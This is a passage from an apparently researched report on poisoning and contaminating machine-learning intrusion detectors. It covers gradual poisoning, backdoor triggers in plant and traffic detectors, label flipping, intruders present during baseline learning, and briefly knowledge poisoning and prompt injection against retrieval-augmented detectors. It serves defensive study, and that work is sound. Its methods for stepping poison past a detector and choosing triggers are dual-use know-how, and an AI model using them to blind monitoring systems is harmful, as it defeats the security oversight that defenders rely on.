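Accuracy counts both false alarms and missed attacks, but the KDDCUP99 figures still give an upper limit on how many attacks each classifier missed. Of the 6,820 examples, 4,820 were attacks. If every error was a missed attack, logistic regression went from missing 3% of them to missing 27%, and the polynomial support vector machine ended up missing 85%. Most of the errors probably were missed attacks, because the poison shifts the boundary so that more attacks pass as normal. The poisoning attack also beat two simpler ways of choosing poison when Li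 and colleagues tried all three on a published intrusion detector based on support vector machines.

In one case, the early rounds of poisoning appeared to improve the model. After five rounds on NSL-KDD, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 85% to 88% on examples resembling its training data, but fell from 77% to 70% on the official test set. A defender who checked each retrained model only against recent data similar to its training data would have missed the decline.

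These results show that the method carries over between classifiers, but they probably exaggerate what a real attacker could do. The 7% limit applies to each round, and the algorithm as published never removes old poison. By the paper's formal definition, an attacker who used the full allowance every time would have supplied more than half of the training data by round 15. The poison also consists of rows of measurements, which Li and colleagues did not turn into real connections. Having to do so would constrain an attacker, and a similar constraint roughly halved the attacker's speed in Kloft and Laskov's tests. The attacker also needs the new examples to be labelled as normal, which is easy if the classifier labels its own training data and much harder if an analyst checks them.

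### Water plants that resisted

In an industrial control system, sensors report values such as water levels to a controller, which operates pumps and valves. An attacker who falsifies a full tank's reading so that it looks nearly empty can make the controller keep filling the tank until it overflows. A detector can catch this by learning how the plant normally behaves and flagging readings that don't fit together.

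Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked a detector based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sequence of readings into a shorter code and then reconstructs them from it. After training on normal operation, the network reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector raises an alert when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. In these experiments the threshold was usually 0.2, with readings scaled so that the training data ran from 0 to 1.

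The attacker knows the network's weights, its settings and when it retrains, and can falsify a sensor's readings. But the controller and the detector receive the same values, so the attacker can't send normal readings to the detector and misleading ones to the controller. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alert. The poisoned detector must also raise no false alarms on clean data, since these would reveal a problem.

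Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms for gradual poisoning. The simpler one starts from readings that the detector already accepts and tries a step halfway towards the planned attack. If the detector accepts the step, it retrains on those readings and the algorithm tries the next step; otherwise, the algorithm shortens the step. The second algorithm works backwards through the network's training to calculate how a small change in the poison would have changed the error on the planned attack, then adjusts the poison accordingly. It usually achieved larger attacks, but in their tests on overlapping sequences each iteration took over a minute, compared with just over a second for the simpler one.

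They first tried both attacks on artificial waves running between −1 and 1. When the detector modelled a long stretch of the wave at once, the attacks succeeded up to a distortion of 0.4. The amount of poison needed grew roughly in proportion to the distortion, and reaching 0.4 took more poison than original training data. The ball model gives a similar figure. If its radius is 0.2 and it never discards old data, a target at 0.4 needs about 1.7 times as much poison as original data. The two detectors are very different, so the match may be partly coincidence.

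When the detector instead modelled short overlapping sequences, as plant detectors usually do, the success of the poisoning depended on the position of the attack. Each false reading then appears in several sequences and has to fit its neighbours in all of them. Neither algorithm could hide any significant attack that pushed the wave above its highest normal point. Kravchik and Shabtai note that attackers usually want this kind of distortion, because an extreme reading makes a controller react.

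The main test used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They contain 51 sensor and actuator values for every second of seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai used ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. In most of them, the false value was far outside the range of the training data. One water level, for instance, reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1.

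Poisoning could not hide any of the ten attacks at full size. The algorithms then tried weaker versions, usually against a detector that modelled only the attacked sensor and one related measurement. Four of these weaker attacks went undetected, with sizes between 0.35 and 0.55, compared with 0.58 to 1.21 for the originals. One of the four needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold, and the detector caught it once the threshold was lowered to 0.1. For the other three, adding two more related measurements to the model prevented poisoning even at a size of 0.25.

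Kravchik and Shabtai offer two explanations. The readings are physically related, so a false water level has to agree with the flow into the tank. The network also has few parameters, so it cannot easily learn a false pattern without getting worse at the true ones. Both are plausible, but the choice of attacks may also have helped the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai left out five other SWaT attacks that falsified sensors, because the readings involved changed too much between the training and test recordings for the network to model them well. The result is therefore weakest as evidence about sensors that drift, for which retraining matters most.

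### Does the later success contradict this?

A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported the first successful poisoning of such detectors, on both synthetic and real plant data. The paper uses the same two algorithms on the same kind of autoencoder. The attacker again has full knowledge of the detector and must avoid triggering alerts during the poisoning or causing false alarms on clean data.

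The two papers differ more in emphasis than in method. The 2020 paper examines whether poisoning could hide the serious attacks in SWaT and concludes that it could not. The 2021 paper aims to show that poisoning is possible at all, which the weaker attacks in the 2020 paper had already suggested. Its abstract reports that the algorithms are effective and discusses countermeasures, but no longer presents the detector's resilience as the main finding. An autoencoder that can be poisoned may still be hard to poison enough to help an attacker.

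Two details of the 2021 paper do favour the attacker. Its detector raises an alert only if the error stays above the threshold throughout a window of consecutive readings. This prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but one well-reconstructed reading in each window is enough to prevent an alert. According to the paper, an attacker who can reach one sensor can also often reach related ones, because they tend to share a location, protection and a supplier. Adding related sensors protected the detector in 2020, when their readings were genuine, but they may protect it much less if the attacker can falsify them too.

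Both papers used recordings, in which the plant can't respond to the poison. In a working plant, if a sensor reports a level slightly too low, the controller lets in more water, and the other readings change in ways the attacker may not want. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, adding more data sets, other network designs and a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. They ran the simpler algorithm in the simulation, where the controller reacts to each false reading, and stress that this makes poisoning much harder. Results from recordings may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could poison a detector in a running plant.

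### A hidden rule instead of a slow shift

The attacks on water plants also require the attacker to know in advance exactly what the sensors will report during the final attack. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic, because the attacker would have to either run the attack once beforehand, and probably be caught, or build a precise simulation of the plant. The researchers tried a backdoor instead.

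Backdoors usually depend on false labels, such as photographs of strangers labelled as people with access to a building. An autoencoder for a plant learns without labels from normal operation, so it treats everything in its training data as normal, including whatever the attacker puts there. Walita and colleagues looked for combinations of actuator states that never occurred in the training data, such as a particular set of pumps being on while others are off. They inserted rows that paired such a combination with genuine sensor readings. During the real attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector, which then tends to classify the situation as normal whatever the sensors show.

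They tested five versions on data from BATADAL, a competition based on a medium-sized water distribution network, with 43 sensor and actuator values and 14 attacks. The best version hid some attacks completely. On average, the detector recognised 19% of the readings taken during attacks when the attacker used the trigger, compared with about 67% without it. Unlike the earlier poisoning, the backdoor also worked for attacks that nobody had planned when they inserted it.

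The backdoor requires much more access, however. Kravchik's attacker falsifies sensors in the field, while Walita's writes whole rows into the training set, as an employee or the company that trains the detector might, and later changes both sensor and actuator values on their way to the detector. A detector that retrained only on data it had already accepted might well reject a combination of pumps it had never seen, so the backdoor mainly threatens the first training set and anyone who buys a detector from an outside supplier.

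### What separated the successes from the failures

Success depended more on what the attacker could write into the data than on what the attacker knew about the detector. The attacker in *BEBP* succeeded against all six classifiers without knowing which learning method the target used, while the attacker in *Can't Boil This Frog* knew every weight and failed at full size ten times out of ten. Knowing more did help against the same target. On the backbone, it raised the share of missed floods from 24% to 38% for the same amount of chaff.

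Detectors that check one measurement against another are hard to poison only if the attacker does not control both. Chaff on the backbone follows the same route as the later flood, so it raises traffic on the right links together without special effort. In the water plant, a false level reading contradicts an untampered flow meter, and each additional untampered sensor adds another contradiction. Walita and colleagues got around this by supplying entire rows of readings. An office computer's upload total is more like the backbone case than the plant, because whoever controls the machine can produce consistent records of traffic, processes and logins.

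Poisoning is also easier when it has no side effects. Pushing a classifier's boundary into the region of attacks leaves normal examples on the correct side, so users see no new false alarms. But a small autoencoder that learns a false pattern tends to reconstruct genuine ones less well, and the resulting false alarms can expose the attack. This suggests that a defender should treat a rise in false alarms after retraining as a possible sign of poisoning instead of simply raising the threshold. It also suggests that a detector that raises fewer alarms has not necessarily improved.

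The individual percentages deserve less weight than these patterns. The backbone traffic dates from 2004 and the Kyoto traffic from 2009, and KDDCUP99 is older than both. The most quotable figure, a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks, comes from the ANTIDOTE experiments, which tested gradual poisoning on traffic with no long-term change. They do not show how either the attack or the defence would perform over several weeks of real, changing traffic. Chronic poisoning would need to be tested with connections that an attacker can actually make, and the water plant attacks would need to be tested on physical equipment.

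## What if the intruder was there before the learning began?

Most of the attackers described so far try to change a baseline that was learned from honest activity. In a talk in Canberra in March 2017, Deborah Frincke described an attacker who does not need to. She imagined a network that learns a "sense of self" so that it can maintain itself, but ends up "protecting the insider" because an intruder was already inside while it learned. SoS-VO's *Machine learning can also aid the cyber enemy*, a notice of ZDNet's report on the talk, similarly describes how the learning meant to help the network look after itself hides the attacker instead.

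This only requires the intruder to be active while the software collects its examples, whereas the misdirection that Frincke also warned about requires control over the defender's data. A baseline learned from data that already contained malicious activity is contaminated, whether or not anyone meant to poison it. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) lists undetected attacks as one source of such data, alongside misconfigured equipment and deliberate injection.

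In their 2012 guidance, Scarfone and Mell had already warned that a product may observe malicious activity while it builds its first profiles. They add that administrators can sometimes edit a profile to remove known malicious activity. That helps only after somebody has recognised the activity, which is the detector's purpose.

Dean Souleles, chief technology adviser in the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence, described the same difficulty at a conference in Washington in 2019. According to Breaking Defense's *AI, Cybersecurity, & The Data Trap*, he asked how he could tell normal from abnormal and answered, "We simply don't know." The article adds the worst case, in which the intruders were already inside while the software learned. It also explains why people can't easily check the training data. Anyone can label a truck in a photograph, but nobody has an intuitive sense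 of what a computer virus looks like in a log. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, complained at the same event that cyber defence had no equivalent of ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million labelled images.

### Whose activity gets in

An employee might have copied customer records to a private account every Friday for years. A baseline for that employee's work account would correctly describe the copying as normal for the account. The records show no start to the misuse, so no amount of older data would supply a clean period for comparison. The copying is wrong because it breaks a company rule, which the baseline doesn't contain.

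If a thief first uses stolen credentials after the learning period, the account appears on an unfamiliar device or at odd hours. Canale's baselines, for instance, record both devices and hours. If the thief was already logging in while the software learned, the profile combines two people's behaviour, and the software treats the thief's device and hours as normal. The combined profile is also broader than the owner's alone, so it leaves more room for further misuse. But some of the recorded logins are legitimate, and the owner can often identify the ones that were somebody else's.

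An intruder who took over a machine before training leaves traces that don't belong to any person, such as a program that starts with the computer or a regular connection to an outside server, so no account owner can say the activity wasn't theirs. The intruder may also be on several machines, in which case comparing one with another may not reveal the intrusion.

None of these people needs to know that a model exists. They also don't have to work slowly, as in gradual poisoning. During the first learning period there is no detector yet to reject a large step, so activity of any size goes into the baseline.

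### Sixty megabytes

Suppose an office computer normally uploads an average of 50 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 10 MB, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's uploads exceed the average by more than three standard deviations. The alarm level should be 80 MB. But an intruder steals another 60 MB on some days of the learning period. If *p* is the share of days with a theft, the average becomes 50 + 60*p* and the standard deviation becomes √(100 + 3,600*p*(1 − *p*)). The extra term under the root comes from the difference between days with a theft and days without one.

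| Days with a theft | Average | Standard deviation | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 MB | 10 MB | 80 MB |
| 10% | 56 MB | 21 MB | 118 MB |
| 50% | 80 MB | 32 MB | 175 MB |
| Two-thirds | 90 MB | 30 MB | 180 MB |
| All | 110 MB | 10 MB | 140 MB |

On a typical day with a theft, the computer uploads 110 MB. A clean baseline would flag this easily, but three thefts in a 30-day learning period are enough to let it pass. The intruder still runs some risk, because uploads vary from day to day. If they follow a bell curve, about 22% of the days with a theft exceed 118 MB and set off an alarm. An intruder who continues to steal on three days a month would therefore trigger one roughly every six or seven weeks. With thefts on half of the days, that risk practically disappears.

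Intermittent theft raises the alarm level more than daily theft. When the intruder steals every day, the baseline describes a computer that steadily sends 110 MB, and the alarm level is 140 MB. When the intruder skips one day in three, the uploads look erratic and the level reaches its maximum of 180 MB.

The size of the theft hardly matters. If the intruder takes *d* MB on 10% of the days, the alarm level is

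50 + 0.1*d* + 3√(100 + 0.09*d*²).

The root is always larger than 0.3*d*, so the alarm level is always above 50 + *d*, which is the total on a typical day with a theft. This is true whether the computer sends out an extra 60 MB or an extra 60 GB. For an alarm set at *k* standard deviations, the same argument gives a critical share of 1/(1 + *k*²) of the days, which is 20% for two standard deviations, 10% for three and about 6% for four. A defender who raises *k* to get fewer false alarms therefore reduces the number of thefts needed to hide the next one.

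The ten per cent figure is specific to this rule. In Canale's baselines of familiar pairs, such as a person and a dataset, a single event during learning is enough to make a pair familiar. A detector that scores activities by how common they are may still flag one that appeared only rarely during training.

### When the intruder leaves

Some detectors, called two-sided, also flag unusually low values. Suppose the intruder stole 60 MB every day of the learning period and the defenders then remove the malware. Uploads fall back to 50 MB, six standard deviations below the learned average, so the detector raises an alarm on a clean machine.

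What happens after the intruder is removed depends on how the detector retrains. If it uses a rolling 30-day window that includes every day, normal 50 MB days trigger alarms for the first three days. By then, the clean days have widened the baseline enough that the detector accepts them. But as they replace the days with thefts, the upper alarm level first rises from 140 MB, reaching 180 MB on the tenth day. It is still 118 MB when three of the old days remain, and returns to 80 MB only when the last one drops out. For much of the month after a successful clean-up, this detector therefore allows larger uploads than it did while the intruder was there.

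The precaution of keeping flagged days out of the retraining window makes the problem worse here. The detector flags the clean days, so they are left out and its baseline stays at 110 MB. It will raise an alarm almost every day until somebody resets it.

An alarm takes up an analyst's time, but a network that repairs itself could do more damage if its learned description of a healthy machine includes an intruder's programs, accounts or scheduled tasks. Software that restores anything in the description that is missing from the machine will then reinstall what the defenders removed. It might also block their replacement software, because that was not in the original description. Frincke warned of this as a possibility and was not reporting an incident.

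Some "self-healing" networks work differently. Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, used the term for experiments in which the system quickly recognises and patches a vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *The NSA is experimenting with machine learning concepts its workforce will trust*. A list of known vulnerabilities comes from outside the network, so an intruder's presence does not alter it. Patching leaves in place any intruder who has already used the vulnerability, but it does not restore one who has been removed.

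Automatic responses make mistakes even when the baseline is clean. Canale compared automatic containment, based on a language model's verdicts, with a human check of every alert. The automatic version contained 17 attacks, typically within nine minutes, while the human contained 32, typically within 29 minutes. The automatic version took 16 actions a day, two of which hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. A contaminated baseline would add to these errors because it makes some of the defenders' own work look abnormal.

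### How long does an intruder have to stay?

An intruder has to be present for part of the learning period to be included in the initial baseline. These periods are short: 12 hours in Canale's simulation, typically days or weeks in the products Scarfone and Mell describe, and 7 to 180 days for Microsoft Sentinel's lookback windows.

A longer window reduces the effect of a short intrusion on the alarm level. If the intruder in the upload example steals on only three days, the alarm level is about 170 MB with a 7-day window, 118 MB with a 30-day window and 89 MB with a 180-day window. Only the 180-day window would flag a day with 110 MB of uploads. But a longer window doesn't help if the intruder has been there for all 180 days, because the share of days with a theft is the same in every window.

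Intruders who stay a long time are the most likely to be present when a new detector starts learning. Suppose an organisation suffers ten intrusions in ten years, nine lasting ten days each and one lasting three years. The median stay is ten days, which seems shorter than many learning periods. But on a randomly chosen day, the chance that one of the short intrusions is in progress is about 2.5%, while the chance for the long one is 30%. If an intruder is present on the day the organisation switches its detector on, it is the long-term one in about 92% of cases. The median stay is therefore a poor guide to how often learning starts with an intruder inside. The average stay and the number of intrusions matter more, and a few very long stays can dominate the average.

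### Detectors trained with measured amounts of attack data

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by adding known attacks to training data that should contain none. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) did this with six neural-network detectors and three public data sets, using contamination ratios of 0%, 5%, 8% and 12%. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are real. A perfect detector scores 1.

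The largest fall was on KDDCUP, where a detector called DAGMM went from 0.94 with clean data to 0.41 with 12% contamination. This result is a weak guide to the problem because about 80% of the records in KDDCUP are attacks, and the researchers swapped the labels so that the majority counted as normal. The detector therefore learned from attack traffic contaminated with harmless traffic, and its task was to find the harmless traffic.

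The newer CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, recorded on a simulated network, needed no such swap. The score of the best detector on it, DUAD, fell from 0.68 to 0.44, and the share of attacks it found fell from 74% to 47%. A standard autoencoder's score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, and that of another neural network, NeuTraLAD, fell from 0.62 to 0.25. One detector's score barely changed, but it was only 0.33 to begin with.

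DUAD is designed to clean its own training data by repeatedly grouping the examples and setting aside groups that vary too much to look normal. This worked almost perfectly on NSL-KDD, where the score stayed at 0.92 even with 12% contamination. It failed on the 2018 data, where some attacks, especially infiltration from inside the network, overlap with harmless traffic. An established intruder is more likely to resemble the 2018 attacks, because conspicuous intruders tend to be found earlier.

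A larger comparison helps explain why some methods suffer more than others. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on readings from SWaT, the small water treatment plant that Kravchik and Shabtai also used. They added attack readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data. The table shows, for nine of the detectors, the largest fall in F1 under any type or amount of contamination.

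| Detector | What it learns | F1 with clean data | Attacks missed with clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the data are near each reading | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| Sequence autoencoder | How to reconstruct 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
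| Autoencoder | How to reconstruct one reading | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| One-class support vector machine | One boundary around the data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis | The main directions of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histograms | The usual values of each measurement | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

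When randomly chosen attack readings made up 1% of the training data, each of the first three detectors lost more than half of its score. The nearest-neighbour method shows why. It flags a reading if the fifth-nearest training reading is far away, so five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. At 1% contamination, about 500 of the 50,000 training readings would come from attacks. That is an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks in the recording, so an attack can have more than five close neighbours even when it is a tiny part of the data.

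The four most stable detectors summarise the data more coarsely, so a few hundred unusual readings barely affect them. They also missed far more attacks than the others when the data were clean. Contamination did not worsen the isolation forest's performance, but the isolation forest missed 42% of attacks even on clean data. Choosing between a narrow and a broad baseline involves a similar trade-off.

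PCA remained stable when Ozbek and colleagues added a mixture of recorded attacks that nobody had designed to mislead it. It failed on backbone traffic, where the attacker chose the poison to suit the later flood. These results do not conflict, because the Ozbek study provides good evidence about accidental contamination but little about deliberate poisoning.

Both studies probably understate the damage because they chose each alarm threshold using separate, correctly labelled data that included attacks. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that this may be optimistic. A defender with an undiscovered intruder has no such labels and must often set the threshold from the contaminated data. In the upload example, the intruder causes the entire problem by raising the threshold, since the size of a 110 MB day doesn't change.

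In another respect, the water plant figures may overstate the effect of contamination. For every detector except the sequence autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording at random, so two readings taken moments apart could end up one in training and the other in testing. Some of the contamination was therefore almost identical to the attacks the detector later had to find. This is a flaw in a test of how contamination affects the detection of new attacks, but it is fairly realistic for an intruder who does the same thing every day.

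As with deliberate poisoning, the percentages depend on what counts as a data point. An intruder who is active three days a month can produce far less than 1% of a network's records and still supply 10% of the data points in a baseline built from daily upload totals.

### A real intruder, present from the start

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested detectors on a real case of this kind. Their data came from two commercial security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 cloud server users. On one Windows machine, they found an intruder who had arrived before anybody installed a detector. A malicious program in a system folder loaded more code, sent sensitive information to outside websites and copied itself. Nobody knows how the intruder got in, because no records from that time exist.

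The researchers tested five detectors that use provenance graphs. These graphs record which other programs each program started, which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. The detectors learn what such connections normally look like. Each trained on four days of the machine's logs, which contained both harmless and malicious activity, and was tested on one more day. The measure is again the probability that a malicious item gets a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

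| Detector | Intruder's machine, contaminated training | Same test day, trained on clean data from a test machine | A different attack, trained on the four days before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Flash | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Orthrus | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Kairos | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Nodlink | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Four of the five detectors did about as well as guessing on the intruder's machine. This fits Frincke's warning, but the other columns make it hard to blame contamination. In the last column, the training data predated the attack, a cryptocurrency-mining campaign on a cloud server. The same four detectors did little better there, so they seem to be poor at finding stealthy attacks in real data, with or without contamination.

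Training on clean data from another machine did not settle the question either. Three of the four weak detectors improved slightly, but Nodlink fell from 0.94 to 0.55 because the test machine's normal activity was so different from the user's. The ideal comparison would use clean data from the machine the intruder compromised, but no such data exist. This is a basic obstacle to studying established intruders in real networks, and it explains why most measurements come from data that researchers have contaminated themselves.

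Nodlink provides the best evidence that a contaminated baseline does not always hide an intruder. It found an average of 11.4 of the 12 malicious processes even though it had trained on the same intruder's activity. Xiao and colleagues explain that the malicious behaviour was still a small minority of the training data, so the detector continued to treat it as unusual. This sensitivity to rare behaviour also produced about 1,540 false alarms from one machine in one day, too many for any analyst to check. Magic and Flash showed the same tendency on another machine, where about half of their false alarms concerned harmless activities that appeared only rarely in the training data.

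The researchers found their attacks by writing a rule-based system to generate alerts and investigating those alerts by hand, rather than by using any of the five learned detectors. A rule that describes malicious behaviour directly does not depend on what a particular machine did last month.

Most evaluations don't include an intruder who was present before the learning began. Canale's simulation counts only attacks after the learning period, so its results don't cover this case. His tuned system also uses that period to learn exceptions, by noting which rules fire on harmless activity and suppressing them for the accounts or machines concerned. In a real network, it could learn exceptions for an intruder's activity in the same way.

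*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a related problem. In a widely used recording of a staged attack, the labels can identify a malicious process without saying when it turned malicious. If a researcher removes all such processes to clean the training data, those processes look completely new in the test, and the detector gets credit for flagging them. The paper therefore keeps them in the training data, because a real defender would not have known in advance which ones to remove.

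### Would the intruder stand out anyway?

An intruder who was there before the learning began may still be caught, because a contaminated baseline mostly hides more of the same behaviour, and intruders rarely do the same thing forever. Somebody who has spent months quietly reading email may eventually copy a database or disable the backups, and those actions are not in the baseline. In the upload example, three thefts of 60 MB in a month raise the alarm level to 118 MB, but an attempt to take 1,000 MB in one day would still set off the alarm.

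This favours the defender most when the new activity leaves traces in several places. In Canale's simulation, one version of the system combined evidence about connected accounts, devices and programs. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, it found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, while a version that did not combine evidence in this way found 62%. But all those attacks began after learning ended. If the baselines already include an intruder's usual devices and connections, fewer of the intruder's later steps will look new, and the system will have less evidence to combine.

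New activity also stands out only where it is rare. Canale's system gives less weight to warnings that occur often. When he simulated a company that installed 300 harmless new programs a day, warnings about new programs became so common that the system detected only 5% of attacks that used a new malicious program, down from 70%. An intruder's change of behaviour is therefore easier to see on a server that does one job than on a developer's laptop.

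Comparing a machine with its peers is more promising when the intruder's activity never changes, because it does not require a clean period in the machine's own past. The arithmetic of the upload example applies again, with machines in place of days. Suppose one of 20 similar computers uploads 110 MB a day and the others upload 50 MB. The contaminated share is 5% and the group's alarm level is about 102 MB, which the intruder's machine will usually exceed. If the intruder controls two of the 20, the share rises to 10% and the alarm level to 118 MB, so both machines typically go undetected. In a group of only ten computers, even one compromised machine can go undetected, because it also makes up 10% of the group.

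An attacker can plausibly control enough machines for this to matter. The mining campaign that Xiao and colleagues investigated affected more than 2,000 cloud hosts. A defender who compared one of these hosts with similar ones might have found the same malicious program on many of them.

Peer machines are also less alike than in the example. When Xiao and colleagues trained their five detectors on a real user's machine and tested them on a separate test machine, the average score fell from 0.87 to 0.60. The user's machine had no recorded attacks, but its harmless activity included downloads and network connections that resembled the attacker's. Using another machine's history can therefore remove the intruder from the baseline but add harmless activity that makes the intruder easier to miss.

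Peer comparison may be the only kind of baseline that catches the employee who copies records every Friday. It can do so if the employee is one of 50 salespeople and the other 49 never copy records that way. If several colleagues have the same habit, the copying looks normal against the group's baseline too. An organisation's only database administrator, who may have access to everything worth stealing, has no peers to be compared with.

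## What if the defence learns from labelled attacks or reference notes instead?

An anomaly detector can treat an established intruder's activity as normal because it can only compare that activity with the rest of its training data. A classifier also learns from examples of attacks, so it doesn't have to treat frequent activity as harmless. Some newer detectors instead give a language model notes on past traffic to use when classifying new activity. Both approaches need correct records of which activity was an attack, and attackers can interfere with those records too.

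### False labels

Philip Kegelmeyer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, demonstrated the problem in The Next Wave's *Machine Learning* (2019), a special issue of the US National Security Agency's technical magazine. His data came from product inspections, not network traffic, and about half of the items had passed and half had failed. He flipped some of these labels, then trained an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts items by applying a series of tests to their measurements. An ensemble combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

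When Kegelmeyer flipped labels at random, the ensemble stayed accurate on new items until nearly 40% of the labels were false, because most items similar to a mislabelled one still had correct labels and outweighed it. But the defender's estimate of accuracy fell steadily. This estimate came from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The tests counted many correct predictions as errors because they compared them with false labels.

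Kegelmeyer then grouped similar items into clusters and flipped the labels one whole cluster at a time. With 20% of the labels flipped, real accuracy fell to about 75%, while the cross-validation estimate was still about 90%. He calls this a "confidence attack", because the defender confidently deploys a model that doesn't work. Random flipping makes a good model look bad, so the defender may discard it.

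A rough calculation explains both results. Suppose a classifier trained on honest labels is 90% accurate, and an attacker flips 20% of the labels. If the flips fill whole clusters, the classifier learns the opposite rule for those items and gets only 10% of them right. Its true accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. But the test items from those clusters have flipped labels too, so its predictions still match the labels 90% of the time. If the flips are random, the classifier remains 90% accurate but matches only 74% of the labels.

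Checking a few labels by hand would reveal tampering on this scale. A random sample of 20 would contain four false labels on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1%. This works only if the checker can recognise the right label, which is easier for a manufactured part than for a network connection.

An attacker who wants to hide one kind of intrusion can flip far fewer labels. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* uses CIC-UNSW-NB15, a public set of 3.5 million labelled connections. Only 2,102 of them, or 0.06%, are shellcode attacks, in which an intruder gets a victim's machine to run a small program. Relabelling these attacks as harmless could teach a classifier to ignore shellcode. If it handled everything else as before, its accuracy against the true labels would fall by at most 0.06 percentage points. A random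 sample of 20 labels would almost never include a false one.

In Kegelmeyer's experiment, the attacker could write labels directly. In a real network, that might require access to the defender's database or an analyst's account. Defenders also take labels from other detection products and shared malware collections, which gives outsiders another way to influence the labels.

### Do some classifiers cope better?

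*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of classifier on traffic from the internet of things (connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors). Two are ensembles of decision trees (a random forest and gradient boosting), and the others are logistic regression and a deep neural network. The researchers trained them on three public datasets: CICIoT2023, which covers 33 types of attack on 105 devices; Edge-IIoTset, which covers industrial equipment; and N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite malware.

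They poisoned the training data by flipping labels, adding extreme values, adding artificial outliers, and altering attack records to look like harmless traffic. Label flipping did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network declined most, while the tree ensembles declined less but still noticeably. The altered attack records seriously harmed logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other two datasets.

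The paper does not state how much of the data the researchers poisoned, so we cannot infer from the 40% figure how much tampering a network could tolerate. The advantage of tree ensembles may also depend on which labels the attacker chooses to flip. Kegelmeyer's ensemble withstood random label flips, but when the flips were clustered, it did no better than an average single tree.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this purpose. On clean CICIoT2023 data, the random forest was 99.3% accurate, but its F1 score averaged over traffic types was only 74%, because it handled common types well and some rare ones badly. An attacker targeting a rare type could do a lot of harm without changing accuracy much.

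### Hidden rules in traffic classifiers

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a traffic classifier is to add a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some attack records and label them harmless. The classifier learns to treat records containing the trigger as harmless. Ordinary records rarely contain the trigger, so few of them contradict this rule, and a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to teach it.

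*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who cannot change any labels. The attacker sends harmless traffic containing a trigger pattern, and the defender correctly labels it as harmless. Later, the attacker sends malicious traffic with the same pattern. These "clean-label" attacks generally need more poisoned data than attacks with false labels, but they require much less access.

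The classifiers in the study use features computed from groups of connections, such as the number of connections and the total, smallest and largest number of bytes. Each group contains all connections that involve one internal machine and one destination port within 30 seconds. The attacker can add connections to a group but cannot alter or remove existing ones. Additions can raise a total or a maximum and lower a minimum, but cannot lower a total or a maximum or raise a minimum, which limits the possible triggers. The added connections must also be possible in practice, with packet sizes within the allowed limits and ports that suit the protocol.

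To choose a trigger, the attacker first estimates which features most influence the classifier's decisions. The attacker can query the classifier and measure how each feature contributes to its answers, or, without access to it, use a substitute trained on their own data. The attacker then picks suitable values for the important features, finds a real record close to those values, and works out which connections would produce it.

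Severi and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks on several public datasets. Some of the classifiers detected malicious traffic, and others identified which application traffic came from. They report that the attacks work with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned. They also tried to make the poison less conspicuous by adding less traffic or by generating connections with a statistical model of which values normally occur together.

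The attacker still needs a small set of clean, labelled data similar to the defender's. In the experiments, this was 15% of the data originally set aside for testing. The attacker must also get the trigger traffic into the training set with the label "harmless". One version of the attack copies its trigger connections from malicious traffic, so a careful analyst might label them as an attack.

### How small is 0.001%?

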